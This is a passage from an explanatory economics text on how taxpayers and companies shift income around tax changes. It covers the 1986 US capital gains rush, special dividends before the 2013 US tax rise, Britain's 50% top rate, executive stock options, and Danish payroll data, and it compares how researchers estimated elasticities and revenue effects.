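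Auerbach also found little convincing evidence in the national data that permanent changes in the rate had a strong effect. One of the Budget Office's equations implied that revenue would be highest at a rate of 34.6%. When Auerbach estimated the same equation using year-to-year changes, that rate fell to 23.4%. Most of these models also left out expected changes in tax rates, even though the 1986 surge suggested that an expected change might matter more than the rate itself.

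### How a rush misleads a forecast

Comparing 1986 with 1987 is a poor way to estimate how the higher tax rate affected revenue, because much of what people sold in December 1986 would otherwise have been sold in later years. Those early sales raised gains in 1986 and reduced them afterwards. When the top rate rose from 20% to 28%, gains fell by 55% and the tax paid on them dropped from $52.9 billion to $33.7 billion. A forecaster who used only these figures would wrongly conclude that the higher rate cost the government more than a third of its capital gains revenue, and that returning to 20% would recover that money every year.

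Comparing 1985 with 1988 avoids the rush and the year after it. Gains fell by only 5% between those years, and the tax paid rose from $26.5 billion to $38.9 billion. But the economy grew over the same period, and gains fell by 22% as a share of GDP. Some sales that would have happened in 1988 were probably made in 1986, though, which makes the lasting response look larger than it was. Still, changing the years compared turns a large apparent loss of revenue into a large gain.

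Lindsey avoided this mistake, because the five studies used data from before 1986 and the paper modelled early selling separately. One simulation, which assumed that people anticipated the coming rates, put 1986 gains at more than twice their normal level, which was about right. The estimates of the lasting response were less accurate. When Lindsey treated the new rates as permanent, the five studies implied 1987 gains of between $37 billion and $117 billion. Actual gains were $148 billion, despite the crash and the earlier selling.

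From 1987 to 1991, gains were close to the forecast based on Minarik's study, which estimated the smallest response, and well above the other four forecasts. This is fairly strong evidence against the largest estimates, but it does not show that the act raised much money. Taxpayers paid about $161 billion in tax on their gains in those years, including some short-term gains, while Lindsey had projected $152 billion from long-term gains under the old law. That projection assumed that asset values would grow by 8% a year, so the act might have raised more without the crash and the recession.

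Later research has mostly found smaller lasting responses than the studies of individual taxpayers that Lindsey relied on. The Congressional Research Service converts the estimates to a common measure, the percentage fall in gains for a 1% increase in a tax rate of 22%. The estimates range from about 0.3 to 3.8 in studies from the 1980s, and from about 0.2 to 1 in eleven studies published since 1990. Many of the newer studies compare states, as Burman and Randolph did, so they are less likely to pick up people who are only choosing a good year to sell.

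The remaining disagreement still makes a large difference to expected revenue. The Service calculates that adding five percentage points to the tax rate in 2025 would have raised $69 billion if nobody responded. Under the smallest of the eleven estimates of the response, it would have raised $52 billion, and under the largest it would have lost about $5 billion. Congress's official forecasters use a response of 0.68, which gives about $20 billion. The Service thinks the true response is probably below 0.5 and that the official revenue forecasts are therefore too low.

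The 1986 rush could also have misled anyone forecasting the effect of a tax cut. Economists generally expect a cut to set off a burst of sales by people who have been waiting for one. President George H. W. Bush proposed lowering the rate on gains again in 1990, but the Service doubts that a cut then would have set off very many sales, because investors had already sold so much in 1986.

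## Dividends and top incomes before the 2013 tax rise

At the start of 2013, the top US federal tax rate on dividends and long-term capital gains rose from 15% to 23.8%, and the top income tax rate on pay rose from 35% to 39.6%. The increase in the tax on gains was about the same size as in 1987, but this time taxes on dividends, salaries and business profits also rose, so researchers could compare how much of each type of income people moved. They could also see how companies behaved, because directors decide when a company pays a dividend.

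### What was certain and what was only likely

The increase came from two laws. The first was the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. From January 2013, it imposed a surtax of 3.8% on investment income and 0.9% on pay for couples with incomes above $250,000. High earners had almost three years' notice, though Saez (2016) notes in *Taxing the Rich More* that a slight chance of repeal remained until Obama won re-election on 6 November 2012.

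The second part of the tax rise was only likely. Tax cuts from 2001 and 2003 had lowered the top income tax rate to 35% and the rate on dividends to 15%. Congress had extended them once, in December 2010, and they were due to expire at the end of 2012. If Congress did nothing, dividends would again count as ordinary income, with a top rate of 39.6%, or 43.4% including the surtax. Saez writes that after the election it was almost certain that top earners would pay more, but nobody knew how much more or where the threshold would be. Obama signed the final law on 2 January 2013. It set a 20% rate on dividends and capital gains for couples with taxable income above $450,000.

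Directors deciding in November whether to pay a dividend early therefore had to consider several possible tax rates. A top-rate shareholder would keep $85 of a $100 dividend paid in 2012.

| Possible top rate on dividends in 2013 | Kept from $100 paid in 2013 | Gain from paying in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (surtax only) | $81.20 | 4.7% |
| 23.8% (surtax and the 20% rate) | $76.20 | 11.5% |
| 43.4% (surtax and full expiry) | $56.60 | 50.2% |

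The surtax alone made it worth paying dividends early, provided the money would earn about the same return outside the company as inside it. Directors were unsure only how much shareholders would save, so they had little reason to wait for Congress.

### The surge in dividends

Companies are reluctant to cut a regular dividend once they have raised it. A special dividend is a one-off payment with no promise of another, so it suits a company that wants to pay out money before a deadline.

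Hanlon and Hoopes (2014), in *What do firms do when dividend tax rates change?*, looked for special dividends paid in the last two months of 2010 and 2012, just before the lower tax rates were due to expire. They used monthly dividend records for American listed companies going back to 1980, excluding investment funds and foreign companies. They found a surge in both periods, although the 2010 tax rise never came. Studying such short periods makes it less likely that the economy or rising profits explain the surge, a common problem in studies of the 2003 tax cut.

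They also tested whether companies moved their regular dividends. Companies that normally pay one in January could avoid the higher rate by paying a few weeks early. Krupa and Utke (2019), in *Whose Taxes Matter?*, repeated the test by checking whether companies that had paid a regular dividend in January paid the next year's in December instead. In 2010, 8.2% did, compared with 46.3% in 2012. This is clear evidence of retiming, because the companies would almost certainly have paid these dividends anyway.

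The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago counted 711 special dividends in November and December 2012, compared with 214 in the same months of 2011 and 276 in 2013.

### Why the counts differ

Other published counts are much lower, mainly because they cover fewer companies or a shorter period. *The Impact of Special Dividend Announcements, Insider Ownership, and Tax Increases* (Mellet, 2013), a New York University student paper, uses a smaller sample, but it also includes monthly Standard & Poor's figures that add up to the same 711 for November and December. Two press reports, Treasury & Risk's *special dividends surge fourfold* (2012) and Fortune's *Don't believe the hype about special dividends*, were published before the rush ended.

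| Where the count appears | Companies covered | Period in 2012 | Special dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellet, from Standard & Poor's | Listed on the main American exchanges | October to December | 765 |
| Mellet, own sample | New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, paid in dollars by 31 December | October to December | 320 |
| Treasury & Risk, from Bloomberg | Russell 3000 index | End of September to mid-November | 59 |
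| Fortune, from Birinyi Associates | S&P 500 index | From 1 October | 15 |

Some sources also count dividend increases instead of special dividends. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Fourth Quarter 2013 Dividend Rate Increases $12.7 Billion* (2014) reports that 1,266 companies raised their dividends in the last quarter of 2012, up from 649 a year earlier. Sources disagree about the number of special dividends in 2010. The data company Markit, cited in The Daily Beast's *fiscal cliff fears drive huge spike in dividend payouts*, found 58 in November and December, whereas Standard & Poor's found 97 in November alone. A comparison between years is therefore reliable only if both figures come from the same source.

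The Standard & Poor's series is the most useful for measuring the rush, because it also shows what normally happens at the end of the year. From 2004 to 2011, companies announced an average of 292 special dividends in the last quarter, most of them in December. In the last quarter of 2012 they announced 765, which was 473 more than usual. They announced 291 in the first three quarters of 2012, which were ordinary, so a normal year has about 583, or 49 a month. By this measure, the excess equalled nearly ten months of normal announcements.

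### How much money moved

A count gives a small company's payment the same weight as Costco's, so it is a poor measure of how much money moved. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's national accounts, estimated the amount in *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2012* (2013). Special and early payments added $25.8 billion to personal dividend income in November and $291.0 billion in December. These are annual rates, or what people would receive if the month's pace continued for a year. Dividing their sum by 12 gives about $26.4 billion in actual payments over the two months. According to a New York Times report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *2013 Tax Hike Spurred 2.6% Income Spike in December 2012*, BEA put all special and early dividends in the fourth quarter at $39.5 billion, including those that did not go to individuals.

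Before the rush, individuals were receiving dividends at a rate of about $700 billion a year, or $58 billion a month, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times article *Pay rose sharply before 'fiscal cliff' deal was reached, data show*. The $26.4 billion was therefore less than half a month of normal dividend income. The rush looks huge as a share of special dividends but modest as a share of all dividends, because most dividends are regular payments spread through the year and most companies brought forward one payment at most.

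The reversal was also much smaller than the surge, at least at first. BEA estimated that early payment reduced dividend income in January 2013 by $81.0 billion at an annual rate, or about $6.8 billion for the month, which is a quarter of the amount paid early. Companies moved some of the rest forward from later in 2013. The Washington Post Company, for example, paid its 2013 dividends early (Zeitlin 2012, *fiscal cliff spurs record special dividend payouts*).

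Much of the remainder probably came from cash that companies had no firm plans to pay out. Mellet notes that American companies outside finance held a record $1.74 trillion in cash and similar assets in September 2012, and that they could borrow very cheaply. These companies could pay out years of accumulated profits, just as shareholders in 1986 could realize years of accumulated gains. The Chicago Fed counted more special dividends in late 2013 than in late 2011, so there was no obvious slump a year later. Without the tax rise, companies might have paid the money out gradually over many years or spent it on something else. Hanlon and Hoopes found that share buybacks did not change on average, so companies do not seem to have simply switched from buybacks to dividends.

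According to BEA's estimates, employers also brought forward about $3.75 billion in bonuses and other irregular pay, a seventh of the figure for dividends. Together, the early dividends and pay distorted the national figures for personal income, which rose by 2.6% in December and fell by 3.6% in January. BEA (2013) calculated that without these and other unusual items, income after tax rose by 0.3% in each month.

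### Which companies acted, and for whom

Many shareholders, such as pension funds, had nothing to gain from an early dividend because they generally pay no tax on dividends. If companies were responding to the tax, those with more shareholders who owed tax on dividends should have been more likely to pay one early.

Krupa and Utke tested this using a classification of big investors by whether they trade as though taxes matter. Institutions that do not, which the researchers call tax-insensitive, held 44.7% of the average company in the sample. The researchers then compared companies' dividends in late 2010 and late 2012 with those at other times between 1991 and 2017, allowing for each company's size, cash and profitability.

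For a company owned entirely by individuals, a dividend paid in the last two months of 2012 was 11.7 percentage points more likely than usual to be a special one. Each percentage point of tax-insensitive ownership reduced that increase by about 0.1 points, so it was about 7 points for a company with the average level of such ownership and too small to distinguish from zero for one owned entirely by tax-insensitive institutions. Among the 404 companies that usually paid a regular dividend in January, those with more tax-insensitive ownership were also less likely to move it to December.

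Executives and directors pay tax on the dividends they receive, and they decide or influence when the company pays dividends. Hanlon and Hoopes found that companies were more likely to pay a special dividend, or to move a regular one, if insiders owned a relatively large share. Insiders may have understood what taxable shareholders wanted, or they may mainly have been reducing their own tax bills.

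Krupa and Utke's results give some support to the second explanation. Insider ownership still made a special dividend more likely in the third of companies where tax-insensitive institutions owned the most, an average of 78% of the shares. In those companies, most of the money went to investors who saved no tax by receiving it early. But the link between insider ownership and special dividends weakened where more of the shares belonged to tax-insensitive institutions with large, long-term stakes, which tend to watch managers closely. Companies where these institutions held more shares were also more likely to pay a January dividend early, so the institutions did not oppose early payment in general. Krupa and Utke conclude that they restrained insiders who gave too much weight to their own taxes. However, these institutions held only about 5% of the average company, and the study cannot rule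 out that the companies they chose differed from the rest in other ways.

Other shareholders do not seem to have lost out. In Mellet's sample of 320 announcements, the company's shares beat the S&P 500 by an average of 2.2 percentage points over the five days around the news. The tax saving cannot easily explain a gain that large. If a special dividend is worth 5% of the share price, avoiding an 8.8-point tax rise saves a top-rate shareholder only 0.44% of the price. *Pricing Firms' Responsiveness to Shareholder Tax Incentives* (2013) also finds that prices rose by more than the tax saving in 2010 and 2012, and suggests that investors value companies that respond to what shareholders want.

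### Were the early payers just habitual payers?

Fortune argued in December 2012 that special dividends were hardly a new trend. Of the 15 S&P 500 companies that had announced one since the start of October, 11 had paid one within the previous three years. The casino company Wynn Resorts, whose founder complained loudly about higher taxes, had paid one in six of the previous seven years. The $13 billion of special dividends announced so far in 2012 was also less than the totals for 2003, 2007 and 2010.

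Figures for the whole quarter contradict this. Fortune's article appeared early in the rush, and companies made 483 of the quarter's 765 announcements in December. The article also looked only at America's largest companies, which one would expect to respond least because insiders usually own a small share of them and tax-insensitive institutions own a lot. One of the three years with a higher total was 2010, when companies were also trying to beat an expected tax rise.

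Fortune was right that many companies pay special dividends every year. If the usual 292 would have come in the last quarter anyway, habit explains 38% of the 2012 total but not the other 62%. A company that regularly pays special dividends may also have responded to the tax by paying more than usual or paying sooner. Companies' own explanations are inconclusive. Just over a dozen of the 59 in Bloomberg's count said they were acting because of the tax.

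### Top incomes and capital gains

Dividends were only part of the response. Saez, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used published tax statistics to measure the top 1% of families' share of all reported income. Using a share removes the effect of general economic growth. That share was 19.6% in 2011, 22.8% in 2012 and 20.0% in 2013. The economy and the stock market grew in both 2012 and 2013, so neither explains the rise and fall.

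Families just below the top 1%, whom the tax rise barely affected, showed no such spike. Within the top 1%, the richest tenth accounted for most of the spike. This group's share of income rose by 2.4 percentage points in 2012, while the share of the other nine-tenths rose by 0.7 points, even though the two groups had similar total incomes. The very rich receive a larger share of their income as capital gains and dividends, and they probably have more control over when they receive it.

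Saez calculates a short-run elasticity by comparing the fall in the top 1%'s income share between 2012 and 2013 with the fall in the amount they kept from each extra dollar. They kept about 67.8 cents in 2012 and 60.5 cents in 2013, a drop of 11.4% on a logarithmic scale. Their income share fell by 13.2% on the same scale, so the elasticity is 13.2 divided by 11.4, or 1.16. Saez repeats the calculation for each type of income.

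| Type of income | Elasticity, top 1% | Elasticity, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | 3.16 | 3.53 |
| Dividends | 3.19 | 4.01 |
| Business income | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Wages, salaries and pensions | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| Interest, rent, royalties and trusts | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| All income | 1.16 | 1.84 |

Capital gains and dividends were equally responsive, but capital gains are a much bigger part of top incomes and produced most of the spike. The response of pay came largely from the top 0.1%, probably because they could choose when to exercise stock options or receive bonuses, as Austan Goolsbee had found before a tax rise in 1993. Dividends had not responded in 1993, when companies had good tax reasons to keep their profits. Saez suggests that they responded before the 2013 rise because companies had learned to use special dividends after the 2003 tax cut, and partly because private equity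 firms, which often take cash out of the companies they own, had grown.

The rush to realize capital gains in 2012 was much smaller than in 1986. Saez's elasticity implies that the top 1%'s gains fell by about a third relative to all income between 2012 and 2013. The same calculation for 1986 and 1987 gives an elasticity of 10.54 and a fall of about two-thirds. Saez thinks the difference might be because investors had longer notice in 1986, when both chambers had passed versions of the reform by June. This explanation seems less convincing for the surtax, which had been law since 2010, but investors were not sure of the rest of the 2013 increase until November 2012.

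These elasticities measure the swing between two unusual years. A dollar moved from 2013 to 2012 counts twice, because it raises one year's income and lowers the next year's. Saez estimates that the top 1% moved about 11% of their 2013 income into 2012, or 1.3 months' worth. The estimate depends heavily on what a normal year would have looked like. If the top 1%'s normal share of income was halfway between the two years, at 21.4%, they moved about 6.5% of a year's income, or 0.8 months' worth. If their share would have stayed at its 2011 level, the excess in 2012 was 16%, or two months' worth, but then 2013 had no shortfall. A shift of roughly one to two months seems reasonable.

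Some people who moved income ahead of the tax rise did not delay their donations, though doing so would have saved them more tax. A donation reduces taxable income, so it saves more when rates are higher. Waiting until 2013 to give would have saved a top-rate donor an extra $4.60 in tax on every $100. But donations by the top 1% rose in 2012 and fell in 2013, along with their incomes. This may be because companies and fund managers made many of the decisions about income, whereas donors decided for themselves when to give.

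### The effect on revenue

The government lost less revenue from moved income than you would expect from the large elasticity, because people still paid tax on that income at the 2012 rates, which were about three-quarters of the new ones. Saez estimates the loss at 19% of the extra revenue the government would have collected in 2013 if nobody had changed their behaviour. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation uses the elasticity that counts moved income twice.

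Saez estimates the lasting effect by comparing 2011 with 2015. The top 1%'s share of income rose from 19.6% to 22.0%. If it had kept growing as it did between 2009 and 2011, it would have reached about 22.7%. The gap implies an elasticity of 0.26, less than a quarter of the short-run figure.

The share of expected revenue lost is the elasticity multiplied by 1.5 and by t/(1 − t), where t is the original tax rate of 32%. The 1.5 reflects how far top incomes extend above the threshold where the higher rate starts. The government collects the higher rate only on income above that threshold, but loses tax on the whole reduction in income. Saez puts the result at 19%, so the government kept about four-fifths of the extra revenue it would have collected if taxpayers had not responded.

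This estimate is much less certain than the evidence of a rush. The trend from 2009 to 2011 covers only two years of recovery from a deep recession, and the top 1%'s share fell slightly in the second year. If Saez instead assumes that the share would have followed its slower trend since 1978, the elasticity becomes −0.44, which would mean that top incomes grew faster than expected despite the higher tax. A steeper trend would give a larger response and a larger loss. The choice of trend matters much less for the short-run elasticity, which stays between 1.16 and 1.49 under all three assumptions Saez tries.

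## High incomes before Britain's 50% rate, and the shortfall that followed

When reported incomes fall after a tax rise, people have already taken some of the missing income at the old rate. The rest may be a lasting loss, because people work less, move abroad or avoid the tax. Britain's 50% income tax rate is a useful example of how researchers separate the two. The tax authority published its method, and two economists later repeated the work with better data and got quite different answers.

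HM Treasury (2008) announced a 45% rate on income above £150,000 in November 2008, to start in April 2011. The top rate had been 40% since 1988. On 22 April 2009 the government replaced that plan with a 50% rate starting a year earlier, in April 2010. Taxation's *Tax rate changes brought forward* (2009) reported that day that the top rate on dividends would also rise, from 32.5% to 42.5%. British tax years start on 6 April, so high earners had almost the whole of 2009–10 to take income at the old rates. Those who did kept about 17% more of a dividend, or 20% more of a bonus, than they would have after the change.

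The government described the 50% rate as temporary, and in March 2012 the next government announced a cut to 45% from April 2013. High earners therefore had reason to bring income forward before April 2010, and later to delay it until the rate fell. In *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) paper, Browne and Phillips (2017) point out that reported incomes did not reach their long-run level in any year of the 50% rate.

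### How much income moved

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, published its analysis alongside the 2012 Budget. It had tax returns for 2010–11, but it also needed to know what people would have reported at a 40% rate. It started by building a counterfactual for everyone with an income above £150,000. In data going back to 1995, that group's income had risen and fallen with share prices and with the income of people who earned between £115,000 and £150,000, whom the new rate did not reach. HMRC summarized the relationship in an equation:

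growth in top incomes = 1.116 × growth in the comparison group's income + 0.382 × growth in share prices

For example, if the comparison group's income grew by 5% and share prices by 10%, the equation predicts that top incomes would grow by 9.4%.

HMRC then compared the prediction with the tax returns. The top group reported £116 billion in 2009–10, according to the BBC's *Budget 2012* (2012), and HMRC estimated that £16 billion to £18 billion of this was income brought forward. That is about two months of normal income, at the top of the range that Saez's figures imply for the richest Americans before 2013. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) notes that the official costing of March 2010, published weeks before the new rate began, made no allowance for income brought forward.

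Much of the early income was dividends that owner-directors took from their own companies. Browne, in *The 50p income tax rate* (2012), reports that the top group's dividends grew by 78% in 2009–10 and then fell by 73%, to about half their 2008–09 level. If dividends would otherwise have stayed at their 2008–09 level, people moved more than nine months' worth into 2009–10, and the shortfall the following year was about six months' worth. The American rush of 2012 moved less than half a month's worth, but that figure covers all individual shareholders, most of whom had no say in when a company paid.

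A one-off tax on bank payrolls in 2009–10 made it less attractive to pay bankers' bonuses early. Without it, high earners might have shifted more income ahead of the 50% rate.

### Splitting the shortfall

In 2010–11 the top group reported £87 billion of income, £20 billion less than HMRC's equation predicted. That shortfall combined the drop caused by taking income early with any lasting response to the 50% rate. To separate the two, HMRC had to estimate how much of the income taken early people would otherwise have received in 2010–11 and how much in later years. For example, an owner who paid out three years of profits at once might report low dividends for the next three years.

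HMRC studied people whose income from a particular source had varied by less than 30% over the three years to 2008–09, and treated their average over those years as normal. Suppose an owner normally took £200,000 a year in dividends but took £300,000 in 2009–10. HMRC would assume that the extra £100,000 had all been brought forward from 2010–11. If the owner took £700,000 instead, HMRC would assume that £200,000 of the extra £500,000, a full year's dividends, came from 2010–11 and the other £300,000 from later years.

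By this rule, 45% of the early dividends came from 2010–11, and so did 85% of the early pay. HMRC applied the 85% to all other income too. Altogether, £12.3 billion of the £18 billion came from 2010–11, which left £7.7 billion of that year's gap. HMRC attributed this remainder to lasting changes in behaviour. It amounted to a fall in income of around 8%, while the share that people kept of each extra pound had fallen by about 17%, from 60p to 50p. Dividing the first figure by the second gave an elasticity of 0.48. (The rounded amounts here give a slightly lower result.)

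The OBR used HMRC's work to estimate that the early income added £6.1 billion to tax bills for 2009–10, and that the reversal would reduce them by £5.0 billion, £1.4 billion and £0.6 billion over the next three years. About 70% of the reversal therefore fell in the first year, and the government lost about £1 billion overall.

The estimate of the lasting response depends heavily on how fast the reversal happens. Suppose a group normally reports £100 billion in income a year, but reports £118 billion in the year before a tax rise from 40% to 50% and £80 billion in the year after. The excess is £18 billion and the shortfall is £20 billion.

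| Share of the excess that came from the first year | Reversal in that year | Lasting fall in income | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £18.0 billion | £2.0 billion | 0.12 |
| 70% | £12.6 billion | £7.4 billion | 0.44 |
| 45% | £8.1 billion | £11.9 billion | 0.71 |
| None | £0 | £20.0 billion | 1.20 |

The tax returns are identical in all four rows, yet the elasticity in the last row is ten times that in the first. A second year of returns can help narrow the range, because income should recover strongly if the reversal is fast. Suppose 70% of the excess came from the first year and 30% from the second, and the lasting fall stays the same. Income in the example then recovers from £80 billion to £87.2 billion. If only 45% came from the first year and 17% from the second, it recovers to £85 billion.

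### What a second year of data showed

Browne and Phillips had returns for 2011–12 as well as fuller data for 2010–11. HMRC had estimated total top incomes by scaling up the returns that people filed promptly to allow for the rest. Its estimate of £87 billion was accurate, as the IFS's *50p tax* puts the total at £86.5 billion using the fuller data.

However, the early returns gave a misleading picture of the comparison group's income. More of the group filed promptly than in the previous year, partly because HMRC had been trying to get people to file, so its income appeared to have risen by 6%. The fuller data showed a fall of 4%. Even without the new rate, therefore, top incomes would probably have been lower than HMRC thought. Browne and Phillips cut the estimated shortfall for 2010–11 to £16.2 billion, while the excess for 2009–10 hardly changed, at £17.1 billion.

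Browne and Phillips first kept HMRC's assumption that about 70% of the income brought forward came from 2010–11. That left only £4.3 billion of that year's shortfall to attribute to lasting changes in behaviour, and the elasticity fell to 0.31. For 2011–12, the same assumption gave an elasticity of 0.83, because a further £13.8 billion was missing even if the other 30% had all come from that year. Browne and Phillips thought it implausible that people would respond almost three times as strongly in the second year as in the first.

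A slower reversal is a better explanation. Top incomes grew by around 7% in 2011–12, but so did the comparison group's, so there was no sign of the recovery that a fast reversal should have produced. The OBR suggested in 2014 that much of the 2011–12 growth in top incomes came from the reversal fading, but the comparison group's similar growth makes that less convincing.

HMRC's rule also didn't account for what people later reported. It implied that an owner who took a full year's dividends early would report none in 2010–11, but some still reported dividends that year. The government had also begun withdrawing the tax-free allowance from people with incomes above £100,000, which created an effective 60% rate between £100,000 and about £113,000. Many people had no reason to move all their income, because income below £100,000 faced no such increase and they gained nothing by moving it.

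Browne and Phillips therefore compared the incomes that people with stable incomes reported in 2010–11 and 2011–12 with their usual incomes. They counted any shortfall as income taken early, up to the amount each person had brought forward. They estimated that 45% of the excess came from 2010–11 and about a sixth from 2011–12, which left almost two-fifths for later years. They admit that this rule is also arbitrary, but it at least uses incomes reported after the tax rise.

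| Assumed reversal | Elasticity from 2010–11 | Elasticity from 2011–12 | 2011–12, allowing for delayed income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in the first year, 30% in the second | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 45% in the first year, a sixth in the second | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Half in each year | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The slower reversal brings the two years closer together but does not make them equal. Some people may have needed more than a year to change their behaviour, and others may already have been holding income back because they expected the rate to fall. The last column assumes that people delayed as much income from 2011–12 to 2013–14 as they had brought forward from 2011–12. Its bottom figure also assumes that 62% of the reversal came in the first year, instead of half. If delaying income is easier than bringing it forward, the lasting response could be smaller still.

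### How much depends on the counterfactual

HMRC's equation predicts no growth in top incomes when share prices and the comparison group's income do not change. Browne and Phillips saw no good reason for this restriction, and dropping it reduced the estimated excess for 2009–10 from £17.1 billion to £12.9 billion. Also changing how they measured share prices reduced it to £10.1 billion. At that level, the shift would be little more than one month of normal income instead of two.

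A higher estimate of what incomes would have been without the 50% rate raises the estimated lasting response in two ways. Less income appears to have moved into 2009–10, so the reversal can explain less of the later shortfall. The shortfall also looks larger. With both changes and the slower reversal, the elasticity for 2010–11 rises from 0.58 to 1.26.

Each version of the equation uses only twelve yearly observations, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to about two. On this evidence alone, Browne and Phillips could only just be 95% confident that any income had moved early. The huge swing in dividends makes it hard to doubt that some did, but it does not show how much moved in total.

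The comparison group also has problems. Browne notes that someone who cuts their income from £160,000 to £140,000 to avoid the new rate joins the comparison group and raises its total. The withdrawal of the tax-free allowance may also have changed how much income people in that group chose to report. The OBR points out that top earners depend more than others on investments and jobs in finance, both of which did badly in these years, so their incomes might have lagged even without a tax rise.

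These uncertainties make it hard to say whether the 50% rate raised any money. In March 2010 the government expected an extra £2.6 billion a year, assuming an elasticity of 0.35. HMRC, using its estimate of 0.48, put the figure at about £1.1 billion. Browne and Phillips's preferred estimates, 0.58 and 0.95, imply that the rate lost money.

They use a standard formula for the tax rate that raises the most revenue:

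revenue-maximizing rate = 1 / (1 + 1.7 × elasticity)

The 1.7 reflects how far British top incomes extend above the threshold. An elasticity of 0.46 gives a rate of 56%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 37%. These rates include National Insurance, Britain's payroll tax, so the best rate of income tax alone is lower.

The figure of 0.46 comes from Brewer, Saez and Shephard's earlier work on British tax changes from the 1960s to the 1980s. Governments generally applied those changes as soon as they announced them, so people had little chance to shift income first. That makes the figure a useful check, although tax rules and the ease of moving abroad had changed a lot by 2010. The OBR accepted an elasticity of 0.45 for its forecasts but stressed the "huge uncertainties" around it. HMRC's *Direct effects of illustrative tax changes bulletin (June 2025)* still warns of significant uncertainty about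 how top-rate taxpayers respond.

Some of the income counted as lost may also return much later. A high earner who pays more into a pension, or an owner who leaves profits in the company, pays less tax now but will probably pay some when the money comes out. Two years of tax returns are too few to distinguish this delayed income from income that is permanently lost.

### Waiting for the 2013 cut

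People had just over a year's notice of the cut to 45%. By waiting, they could keep £55 of each £100 instead of £50, a gain of 10%. That was half the gain from bringing income forward into 2009–10. The OBR expected people to delay around £6.25 billion of income, or about 0.8 months' worth at the 2011–12 level.

The OBR later estimated that delayed pay reduced the tax employers deducted in 2012–13 by around £1.7 billion, less than the £2.4 billion it first expected. At a 50% rate, £1.7 billion of tax corresponds to roughly £3.4 billion of pay. Employers held back much of this pay from the end of the tax year until the start of the next. The estimate excludes dividends, because people pay tax on those later, through their own returns.

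### American executives and their stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. With the most common type, the executive owes income tax on the profit only when they use, or exercise, the option. Executives can typically exercise an option three to five years after receiving it, and it expires after ten, so they can choose among several tax years at almost no cost.

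In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich*, Goolsbee (2000) used the pay records of several thousand American executives from 1991 to 1995 to study the 1993 rise in the top federal income tax rate from 31% to 39.6%. He tested whether income responded to the next year's tax rate as well as the current one. If so, executives were probably changing when they took income, not only how much they earned.

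The short-run elasticity was above 1, but after one year it was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero. Almost all of the response came from executives who exercised options in 1992 and then fewer in 1993. Executives without options were only a sixth as responsive, and salaries and bonuses hardly responded. Goolsbee could see which type of pay had moved because his data recorded each type separately, whereas HMRC had to infer most of this from totals.

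The response was also highly concentrated. These few thousand people accounted for as much as 20% of the change in wages and salaries among the million richest taxpayers, and a single executive accounted for more than 2%.

Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with their own data but disputed his explanation. They found no similar shifting around the two American tax reforms of the 1980s, when executives would have gained by waiting for lower rates. They concluded that rising share prices contributed more than the tax change to the large option profits of 1992. If they are right, Goolsbee's short-run elasticity partly reflects those rising prices. His long-run estimate is less affected, because neither explanation implies that the tax rise permanently reduced executives' income.

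### Danish payrolls, month by month

Annual figures cannot show whether income moved by two weeks or eleven months. Danish employers, however, have reported every employee's pay monthly since 2008. *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income* (Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov, 2016) uses these records to study a cut in the top tax rate on earnings from 63% to 56%, which took effect on 1 January 2010, seven months after parliament passed it. Employers could legally pay wages up to six months late, so an employee whose employer agreed could receive autumn pay in January and keep about 18% more of it.

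The researchers compared about 219,000 private-sector employees who stood to gain from waiting to be paid with about 110,000 who earned slightly less and had almost no reason to wait. Relative to the second group, pay in the first was 3% below normal in November 2009, 5% below in December and 9% above in January. The drop and the rise almost match, as we would expect if pay was only delayed. Three months also left little time for anything else to change.

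Only 2.7% of those with an incentive to shift their pay produced this pattern. The researchers counted someone as having shifted pay if, compared with the same months of 2008, it was lower in December 2009 and then higher in January 2010, in each case by more than half an average month's pay. If these people account for the whole January surge, each moved more than three months' pay on average. Large bonuses probably explain this, since a follow-up study by the same researchers found that top managers delayed their year-end bonuses but not their regular salaries.

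Shifting was more common among people who had more control over their pay. Among the best-paid 1% of employees, close to 8% shifted pay. In firms with fewer than 25 employees, 5% to 6% of employees did, compared with about 1% in firms with 500 or more. But among the five best-paid people in each firm, the share was about 6% whatever the firm's size. The researchers found no sign of shifting in the public sector.

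Many people did not act because they did not know about the saving. In a telephone survey a year later, only 17% of those with an incentive knew both that delaying pay would have saved tax and that it was legal. Even among those who knew, fewer than one in ten had shifted any pay. Some could not afford to go without a month's wages, and people with little savings were somewhat less likely to shift. Others presumably had employers who would not cooperate.

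On average, Danish employees with an incentive to shift their pay moved about 0.09 months of it, and the best-paid 1% moved close to 0.3 months. High earners in Britain moved about two months of income for a similar reward. They had almost a year to act, and many could pay themselves dividends from companies they controlled. The Danish figures cover only wages, which an employee cannot move without the employer's help.

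Kreiner and colleagues also used monthly data to remove the moved income directly, without assuming how fast it reversed. Using all the months of 2009 and 2010, they estimated an elasticity of 0.10. Leaving out December and January reduced it to 0.03, and leaving out November as well brought it to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the best-paid 1%, timing could explain all of an elasticity of about 0.25. The researchers caution that the lasting response could still be larger, because people may take several years to change jobs or working hours after a tax cut.

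## Goods, equipment and building projects before a tax deadline

A machine bought early also has to be made, delivered and installed early, so the buyer can't just change the date on the transaction. How much people can buy or build early therefore depends on what sellers have in stock, how long the goods keep, and how fast factories and building crews can work.

### Why a short subsidy should have a large effect

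A railway that needs a new bridge may use it for fifty years. Building it this year instead of next makes little difference to its total value, because most of the use comes much later. If a tax break cuts the cost for this year only, the railway has a strong reason to build now. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, used this reasoning to predict how much equipment firms will buy.

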